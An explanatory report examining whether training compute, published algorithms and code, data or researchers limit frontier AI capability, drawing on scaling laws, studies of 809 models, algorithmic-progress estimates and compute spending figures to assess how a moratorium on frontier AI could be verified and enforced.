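# Compute, code, data or talent: what limits frontier AI capability, and what that means for a moratorium

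## The inputs to a frontier model, and what it means for one to be the limit

The frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the highest level of general capability that any model has reached by a given date. A handful of companies work at the frontier, and they spend heavily to stay there. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You reported in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

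Most other developers are followers, trying to reach a level of capability that another developer has already reached. People disagree about whether followers are held back by computing power, methods and code, data, the supply of good researchers, or skill that nobody writes down. The answer matters because several groups have proposed a moratorium, an agreed or legally imposed halt to developing AI above some level. A moratorium can restrain developers only if it covers inputs that they can neither do without nor replace.

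### How developers build a frontier model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has hundreds of billions of parameters. Anyone with the file of trained weights and the hardware to run it can use the model. If the developer publishes the file, as some do, the model has "open weights". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release.

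Staff and contractors first collect data, including text and images, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful content. In pre-training, the model then goes through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicting each next one, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

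Post-training turns the result into something useful. It includes training the model to imitate good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, such as writing a program that runs or getting a sum right. The same experts describe post-training as needing a moderate amount of computing and a lot of labour. They also found that, since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Deployment, which means running the finished model for users, needs chips for as long as anyone uses the model, and more of them if it writes long chains of reasoning before answering.

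AI developers use much of their computing for work other than training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. Those runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, and for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, generating data and training models that were never released. These estimates have wide error bars, and they measure spending. Because chips often sit idle during experiments, final runs may account for a different share of the computation actually performed.

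These stages draw on five inputs. Compute, or computing power, has two main uses in development. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and experiment compute is the computing power used for trial runs and research. Algorithms and code are the methods and the software that carries them out. Data includes text and images, the exercises and automatic graders used in reinforcement learning, and material generated by other models. Researchers decide what to try and interpret the results. Unwritten know-how, which scholars call tacit knowledge, is skill that people learn through practice and personal contact rather than from documents, such as recognising early that a training run is going wrong. Money is not on the list because it helps only by buying the other inputs, some of which may not be for sale.

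### Counting operations, and scaling laws

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. For every token, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter. Working backward, to find out how each weight should change, takes about four more. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore

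C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Chinchilla, a 2022 model, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives a training compute of about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 170 times as much.

What does a developer get for more compute? Researchers usually measure the result as loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. A scaling law relates loss to an input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

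L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C can stand for compute, data or model size, L∞ is a floor that the loss cannot get below however large C becomes, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as C grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) established these laws for language models and found an α of about 0.05 for compute, using a version of the formula without a floor. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability, since particular abilities can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly.

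Each of these laws comes with a condition that matters a good deal here: it holds only while the other inputs are not in short supply. Kaplan and colleagues combined parameters and data in one formula,

L(N, D) = [(Nc / N)^(αN/αD) + Dc / D]^αD

with αN ≈ 0.076, αD ≈ 0.095, Nc ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³ and Dc ≈ 5.4 × 10¹³. Take a model with one billion parameters and one billion training tokens. By this formula, ten times as many parameters and the same text would lower its loss by about 1%. Ten times as much text and the same parameters would lower it by about 13%. The model is short of data, and making it bigger hardly helps.

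Leading developers misjudged this balance for a time. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most additional compute into larger models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests. Gopher's developers could have built a better model with the same compute if they had known this, and after 2022 any later developer could learn it from the paper.

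Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curve, which flattens towards a ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour) that closely followed the predicted curve. Its experiments also showed that methods that do better with little compute can do worse with a lot. A developer without enough compute for large trials may therefore be unable to tell which of its ideas are good.

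### Effective compute, substitutes and complements

Better methods and data can substitute for more chips. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the methods and data used with it. If a new method needs a third as much compute as the old one for the same result, its compute-equivalent gain is three. According to an Epoch AI essay on software progress, OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as the company's much older GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

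Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. In the effective-compute formula, compute and efficiency are perfect substitutes, so a developer with a third as many chips as a rival can match it by using methods three times as efficient. Two inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other, as with parameters and text in the example above.

Real inputs rarely fit either description exactly. Some methods are scale-dependent innovations, whose benefit grows with training compute, so a small developer who copies one gains less than the large developer who invented it. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, doesn't fit exactly either. It makes an existing level of capability much cheaper to reach, but someone must first build the stronger model, and Epoch AI cautions that distillation does not lower the cost of going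 beyond that model's capabilities.

### When an input is the limit

An input is limiting if adding more of it would raise capability, while adding more of the others at feasible cost would not. Which input is limiting depends on the developer, the date and the goal, so an input that holds back one company may be plentiful at another.

Calling an input the limit is a stronger claim than calling it necessary or expensive. Every language model needs text, but anyone can download a large crawl of the web. A company may pay its researchers enormous salaries and still have as many as it can use, so that hiring more would do little for its models.

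The easiest mistake is to take the input that explains most past progress for the one that stops a given outsider. An invented example shows the difference. Over five years, a leading company raises its training compute 100-fold and makes its methods ten times as efficient. Its effective compute grows 1,000-fold, or three factors of ten, and compute supplied two of the three. Now two outsiders try to match it:

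- A cloud company owns as many chips as the leader but trains with the methods of five years ago. It falls short by a factor of ten. More chips would close the gap in principle, but no supplier can deliver ten times the leader's stock. Methods are its limit.
- A university group knows every method the leader uses and has a hundredth of the chips. Compute is its limit.

In this story, compute explains two thirds of the progress, but neither outsider could use that fact to decide what to acquire next. Statistical studies of compute and capability have the same limitation, because they mostly measure correlations among past models.

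The words "at feasible cost" matter in the definition because the cloud company could compensate for its outdated methods by buying more chips if chips became abundant. Sometimes two inputs, such as parameters and text, help only if they increase together, and then the pair is the limit rather than either input alone.

### Leaders, followers and buyers of yesterday's capability

What limits AI depends on the developer and the goal, so there are several questions to answer. One is what limits the leading developer. Nobody has yet shown that its next step is possible, so it has to spend resources on experiments that fail as well as on those that succeed.

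The limits on a follower are a separate question, because a follower knows that its target can be reached. It can read papers, hire people who have done the work, and query the leader's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute and finds three ways for it to compensate: inventing better methods faster than they do, replicating their innovations, and training on their models' outputs. Only faster invention could put the laboratory ahead, while the other two mainly help it catch up. Each narrows the gap only if it helps this laboratory more than it helps the leaders. The essay tentatively concludes that all three together probably do not offset a tenfold shortage of compute.

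If followers can skip much of the exploration, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. In Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's, does not. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

Some developers and users only want capabilities that frontier models already have, at a lower price. This gets easier as methods improve and chips get cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, capabilities that appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that can run on a personal computer. Many of these users are therefore limited only by how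 long it takes someone else to publish the weights.

A follower's lag is the time between the first developer reaching a capability and the follower reaching it. A short lag is easy to misread, because the follower might be able to overtake the leader soon or might never have been able to reach the capability first.

### Two arguments about a moratorium

Debate over a moratorium often comes down to two short arguments. The argument from visible compute is that compute limits frontier capability and consists of chips and data centres, which inspectors can find and count, so a halt can be checked. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Dean and Larsen (2026) rely on the same property in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for slowing AI down in which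 companies would log all their computing work in GPU-hours and disclose how much of it goes to capabilities research.

The argument from public code is that a halt cannot hold because the ideas behind capable models, and much of the code, are already public. No treaty can make people forget the ideas or delete every copy of the code, so anyone with enough chips can carry on. Scher accepts part of this, writing that if an agreement controlled compute alone, progress would continue through data and algorithms. The draft agreement he starts from therefore restricts research as well as chips.

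Each argument depends on an assumption about substitutes. The argument from visible compute holds only if uninspected inputs are poor substitutes for inspected chips. The argument from public code holds only if a violator can achieve a lot by running published methods on the chips it can obtain unnoticed. It also matters whether the halt is meant to stop the leader from advancing or to keep followers from reaching the leader's current level.

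The conclusions also differ in kind. "Can be checked" is a claim about verification, establishing whether a party is keeping to an agreement. "Cannot hold" also involves enforcement, which means preventing, stopping or punishing a breach. Inspectors who discover a secret data centre have verified a violation, but the data centre keeps running until someone with the power to close it does so. The draft agreement that Scher discusses obliges each party to prohibit and prevent the restricted research but leaves the penalties open. Scher thinks they could include prison, and he informally expects that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether researchers and investors believe the threat of punishment.

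## Training compute: how much of the frontier it explains

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out whether leading developers owe their position to private methods or to larger training runs. It concluded that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but for much less of the difference between ordinary models. Other evidence suggests a lower figure for the frontier, perhaps half of recent progress.

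### A regression on 809 models

Each model in the study has a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which Mertens and colleagues corrected for lucky guesses. They converted the score into log-odds. A model that gets a fraction p of the questions right has odds of p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The conversion is useful because percentages bunch up near 0% and 100%, where even a much better model gains only a point or two. They then fitted the equation

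Y = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

where Y is the log-odds of a model's score and β₀ is a constant. The other terms are as follows:

- C is training compute, calculated as six times parameters times training tokens, and β_c is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much of it.
- δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in. It stands for shared progress, meaning better methods that spread across the whole field.
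- ν depends on the developer. It stands for developer-specific efficiency, the performance a company gets from given compute beyond what shared methods explain. This is the "secret sauce" of the title.
- ε is whatever remains, such as the effect of fine-tuning one particular model.

Mertens and colleagues estimated β_c at 0.79, which means that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. Dividing another advantage's effect on the log-odds by β_c gives the equivalent increase in compute, in orders of magnitude. Shared progress between the first and last periods added 0.69 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 67%. That is equivalent to about 0.88 orders of magnitude, or 7.5 times the compute. The table applies this calculation to the study's other main results.

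| Difference | Equivalent factor in compute | New score of a model that started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Shared progress, first period to last | 7.5 | 67% |
| Efficient against inefficient models from the same developer (90th against 10th percentile) | 41 | 78% |
| Most efficient developers against small developers | 61 | 80% |
| Growth in the top model's training compute | about 5,000 | 95% |

The frontier result comes from comparing the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute contributed 2.9, which is more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and developer-specific efficiency 0.3. The remaining term subtracted 1.3 because, for its size, GPT-4.5 compared less favorably with other OpenAI models than Llama 2 70B did with other Meta models.

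Mertens and colleagues also divided each top model's score among the four factors. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, roughly the range in their summary. These shares depend on the chosen starting point, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. Looking only at changes in the score avoids this problem. The factors that raised the score added a combined 3.9, of which compute supplied 2.9, or about three quarters.

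Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half is specific to individual models. Efficiency matters even more for matching a capability that already exists. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold during the study, with shared methods and developer-specific efficiency contributing about equally. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the fall was almost 8,000-fold.

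### Why the frontier figure is probably too high

The 5,000-fold growth is measured from Llama 2 70B, which was not at the frontier when it came out in July 2023. OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. The comparison ends with a leading developer's model, so part of the growth is a gap that already existed in July 2023. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier language models grew about fivefold a year up to May 2024. At that pace, it would have grown about 56-fold over the two and a half years of the study.

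GPT-4.5's training compute is also a guess. Mertens and colleagues took their compute figures for large closed models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and the figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. They acknowledged that such estimates are very uncertain, but when they repeated the analysis without them, compute was still the largest contributor to progress at the frontier.

The highest-scoring model in that second analysis is V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a score of 73% and an estimated 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This compute estimate also looks too high. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixteenth as much. The estimates probably differ because the larger one counts all of V3's parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion of them for any one token.

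The difference is big enough to reverse the result. V3 used about five times the compute of Llama 2 70B on Epoch AI's figure, which corresponds to a gain of 0.55 in log-odds. The two models' scores differ by 1.8, so compute would explain about 30% of the improvement. This is only a rough check, because correcting every model of this type would also change the slope. DeepSeek could also learn from the developers ahead of it, so its progress may have depended less on compute than a leader's would.

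The slope is less steep for large models. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation to only the 61 largest models from major developers, β_c fell to 0.47. At that value, a 5,000-fold increase in compute explains about two thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and shared progress is equivalent to about a 50-fold increase in compute, instead of 7.5-fold. The sample is small, but it contains the models closest to the frontier.

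The estimates of developer-specific efficiency are even harder to interpret. The factors of about 61 are for Microsoft and Nvidia, neither of which made the top model in the first or last period. OpenAI is estimated to be about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the margin of error runs from a fifth as efficient to several hundred times as efficient. These estimates don't show whether the leading closed companies have proprietary techniques that make them more efficient.

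Some models may also look more efficient than they are. A model trained on a stronger model's outputs benefits from the compute used to train the stronger model, but the formula counts only the compute used to train the new one. A developer that trains for a particular test will also look more efficient. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems and again found that compute contributed most at the frontier. But efficiency varied much more, with efficient and inefficient models differing by a factor of 186, compared with 41 in the main analysis. They suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics.

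### Compute and methods improve together

Even with perfect data, comparing developers would be a poor way to isolate the effect of compute. Companies that buy more chips can usually afford more researchers and better training data, and a company that finds a good method has a reason to use it in a larger training run. Some methods also help more in large runs, and the equation counts that extra benefit as an effect of compute.

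Experiments avoid this problem. Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues trained many models in the same way with different amounts of compute, so there is little doubt that more compute makes a model better if the data grow with it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar idea to released models. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same methods and data for models of different sizes. The relation they fitted was

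capability = k × ln(C) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data, and k is how much capability rises with compute. Averaged over the three generations, k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

Frontier models gained about 0.55 a year on this scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods alone would have added about 0.30, equivalent to cutting the compute needed for a given capability to a sixth each year. Compute would have to grow 4.4-fold a year to add the remaining 0.25, and Epoch AI estimates that it actually grew between four- and fivefold. On these figures, compute and methods each contributed about half.

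Compute's share of progress could be as low as a tenth or as high as four fifths, because the three generations gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20 and the gain from methods could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 a year. Ho and colleagues' method is still better for identifying cause, because it compares models that differ in little besides compute.

Reasoning models use reinforcement learning to improve long chains of reasoning and spend extra compute on each answer. Mertens and colleagues left out ten such models because they had no data on the compute used for answering. When they added these models back as a check, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although training compute still contributed most. OpenAI trained GPT-5, for example, with less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI describes as a break with the company's habit of using about 100 times more for each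 full generation. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference of about a year's progress at the usual pace.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from 2026, gives a rough idea of how much reinforcement learning added. It discusses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Compute and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year, but then horizons began doubling about every three and a half months. According to the essay, two years at that rate would make horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, without any faster growth in compute. The essay concludes that capability depends less on compute than people had thought.

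That conclusion applies better to the total compute in a training run than to reinforcement learning itself, which also improves with more compute. Epoch AI points out that different kinds of training turn compute into capability at different rates. Two models trained with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in ability, which is a problem for any moratorium that sets its limit in FLOP.

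### Experiments use more compute than final runs

Better methods depend partly on compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The equivalent budgets were $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai, where final runs also took less than half of the money.

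Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' budgets from their stock-market filings. They estimated the cost of the final runs by converting each model's FLOP into hours of chip time. They assumed that chips ran at 15% to 35% of their top speed during pre-training and that an hour cost between $1.50 and $3. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the uncertain estimate for its Hailuo models. Leaving out Hailuo's training runs lowers the share from 22.6% to about 12%, close to the shares at Z.ai and OpenAI.

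These figures show why a developer's total compute matters more than the size of its largest run. If half of recent progress came from better methods, that half still depended partly on chips, since much of the experimental compute went into finding those methods. Testing new methods may also be taking more compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studied 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year.

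A follower can save a lot of money by copying the results of other people's experiments. But MiniMax's whole research budget would have paid for less than a third of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024. Even if MiniMax had known OpenAI's methods perfectly, it would have needed several times as much money, or much cheaper training, to repeat all of those runs.

A recent dispute about Anthropic involves the same distinction. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Its estimates of the speed-up ranged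 from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that training compute is the wrong quantity to rule out. In Tadepalli's example, the pace of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

so that doubling research compute alone speeds progress up by 37%. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The exact share depends on how much research compute Anthropic actually added. METR's finding about training compute and Tadepalli's about research compute can both be right.

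Developers also need chips to serve users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025, while Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving. A moratorium on final training runs alone would not cover most research compute, and a company could move chips from serving users to research.

### Large clusters without the lead

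If compute alone determined capability, the developers with the most compute would have the best models. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which develops the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX.

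xAI built very large data centres quickly, and its models came close to the frontier without pulling ahead. Grok 4 tied with OpenAI's o3 on Ho and colleagues' scale, slightly behind GPT-5. Epoch AI considers both Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size.

This is weaker evidence against the importance of compute than it first appears, because xAI had only about half as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. SpaceX's use of its chips since then is more revealing, because it rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Its prospectus records an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors' analysis of what Anthropic buys. SpaceX may simply want the income, but if it believed its own models lacked only compute, it would have a strong reason to keep those chips.

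Meta is a better counterexample. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's laboratory had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. Yet the Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025 did not take the lead. Meta held back the largest version, Behemoth, and reportedly discussed abandoning it in favour of a closed model. It then spent heavily on hiring, which suggests that its managers did not see chips as the main problem. The comparison isn't exact, since the estimates describe Meta's compute months after it trained Llama 4.

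The companies' positions in compute can also change quickly. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in 2025, but its spending on compute has been quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's has been tripling (You).

These five companies together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of the rest belongs to cloud companies that own enormous numbers of chips and rent them out, but owning chips has not by itself put any of those companies at the frontier.

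### Necessary for the lead, and not sufficient

A developer needs a great deal of compute to lead, but compute alone is not enough. The five developers in Epoch AI's comparison had amounts of compute within a factor of three of each other, and those with more did not always have better models. Epoch AI thinks followers probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage, and the evidence so far fits that view. Compute can therefore limit a developer that has good methods but few chips, while a company in Meta's position in 2025 had more to gain from improving how it used its chips than from adding more.

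The compute needed to match an existing capability keeps falling. If it drops sixfold a year, as in Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. A moratorium with a fixed limit on training compute would slow the leader, but followers could pass today's frontier without breaking the limit. To keep them below it, regulators would have to lower the limit about sixfold every year or slow the research that makes training more efficient.

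## Algorithms and open code: what is public and what it is worth without compute

Better methods may account for about half of recent progress, and many of them are public. An outsider can also download nearly all the software needed to train a language model. But the published methods that have saved the most compute save far more in large training runs than in small ones, so a developer with few chips gets only part of their benefit.

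### What anyone can download

Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Most later refinements are public too. Barnett lists 36 methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and cites a paper for each. Both developers also published long technical reports on how they trained the models.

The software for large training runs is free as well. A large model does not fit on one chip, so its developer must divide the work among many. Nvidia's Megatron-LM splits the calculations within each layer across chips, while ZeRO and FSDP spread out the weights and other numbers that training keeps in memory. Beginners can use simpler libraries such as LitGPT or the one described in *OpenLanguageModel* (2026), which comes with a course on training a first model.

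Some groups publish everything. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released its OLMo models with their training data, code and evaluation tools since February 2024, most recently Olmo 3 in November 2025. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) released all its training data, its modified copy of Megatron-LM and its recipe for verl, an open library for reinforcement learning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release for AMD's chips, which includes the model's weights from every major stage of training.

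Open weights alone give an outsider much less. Ai2's search agent DR Tulu, for example, comes with the code and data used to train it as an agent, but its developers started from another organisation's open-weights model. That model's original data and recipe are not fully available, so nobody outside can repeat the whole process.

With a complete release, a small group can repeat every step at small scale. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model comparable to Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B that cost less than $5,090 to train on consumer graphics cards. Qwen2-1.5B was a small model even when it came out in 2024, and these releases do not let a group with that budget train a frontier model.

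### What the leading companies keep back

Developers have published much less about their newest models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to the new criteria and companies added to the index, but individual developers also became more secretive. Meta, which had documented Llama 3 in detail, published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*). Training data and training compute are among the subjects on which companies disclose least.

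A follower can therefore copy the methods of 2024 with some confidence but has to guess at many of the newer ones. Barnett's list has the same gap, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish enough about their models for the list to include them.

### How fast methods reduce the need for compute

Algorithmic progress is a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a level that takes C operations to reach today will take C / rᵗ after t years.

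For some time the standard value of r was 3, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 from several hundred language models, looking only at pre-training. Later estimates are mostly higher. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* was 6, and Scher's best guess in 2025 was 20, with a range from 2 to 200. In its essay on software progress, Epoch AI suggests about 10 for all stages of training combined, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.

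These figures differ partly because they measure different things. The estimate of three leaves out post-training, which Epoch AI estimates gave the first reasoning models a roughly tenfold gain on some difficult tests. Most estimates also count better data as algorithmic progress.

The choice of models matters too. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* looked at how quickly later models match an earlier one with less compute. A commenter objected that its result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match them with less compute even if the best methods had not improved much. Such a figure may fairly indicate how quickly catching up gets easier for followers, but it overstates how quickly the leaders' methods improve.

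Experiments with small models give much lower rates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and public data collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Each run used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. The newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut it by a factor of only about 1.6 a year.

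Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reached a similar rate from a single case. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat, by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes's rough breakdown is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from software tuned to the chips. Excluding hardware, the improvement is a factor of 100 in seven years, or about 1.9 times per year.

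Patel and Han argue that research on model design mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, by stopping big training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Experiments on small models can't measure that benefit.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much each method had contributed to algorithmic progress, which a 2024 estimate had put at threefold a year. That rate implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

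They started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to see how much it contributes. For each component of a small Transformer, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a set loss when they swapped in an older alternative. Most of the changes affected the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from the older LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text one token at a time, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate effects would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and other methods they had not tested brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

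They then compared the designs at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The losses closely followed these curves:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Early-style Transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The Transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows and its advantage keeps widening. Adding the refinements that came after 2017 raised the exponent only slightly, to 0.093, so they seem to help about equally at any size.

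The other change that becomes more valuable with scale is the correction from Kaplan's proportions of parameters and data to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect from the published scaling laws instead of running experiments. The table shows how many times as much compute would be needed to get the same result without the change, based on their curves and formula at three scales.

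| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM to Transformer | Kaplan's to Chinchilla's proportions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 58 | 1.1 | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 230 | 1.2 | 280 |
| 10²² | 380 | 3.4 | 1,300 |

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues used a training compute of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They estimated that the two scale-dependent changes contributed factors of 352 and 3.7 and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, they measured each one's share by its logarithm. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain by this measure. The 91% figure in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* comes from an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

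The Chinchilla correction can save far more compute on a large cluster than on a single chip. One H100 running at a third of its top speed performs 10¹⁸ operations in about 50 minutes. In a run that size, the correct proportions save about 7% of the compute. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at the same speed performs 10²⁴ operations in about five weeks. In that larger run, by the same formula, a company that kept to the old proportions would need about 18 times as much compute for the same result.

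Other methods are useful only on large systems. Software that divides a model among hundreds of chips does nothing for someone with one chip. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. In 2019 researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern and the benefit was hard to see, but it became important as models grew. On a small version of GPT-2, Josephson's team found that three methods that help at any scale together gave a gain of about 3.5 times.

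### Why the rate depends on the starting point

When a method's value grows with compute, progress can appear to continue after researchers stop inventing anything. Suppose developers adopt the Transformer and then only build larger ones. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM still improves every year, because the Transformer's advantage is greater in larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant two times that of ordinary Transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* questions the constant factor, citing one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies the gain keeps growing with compute.

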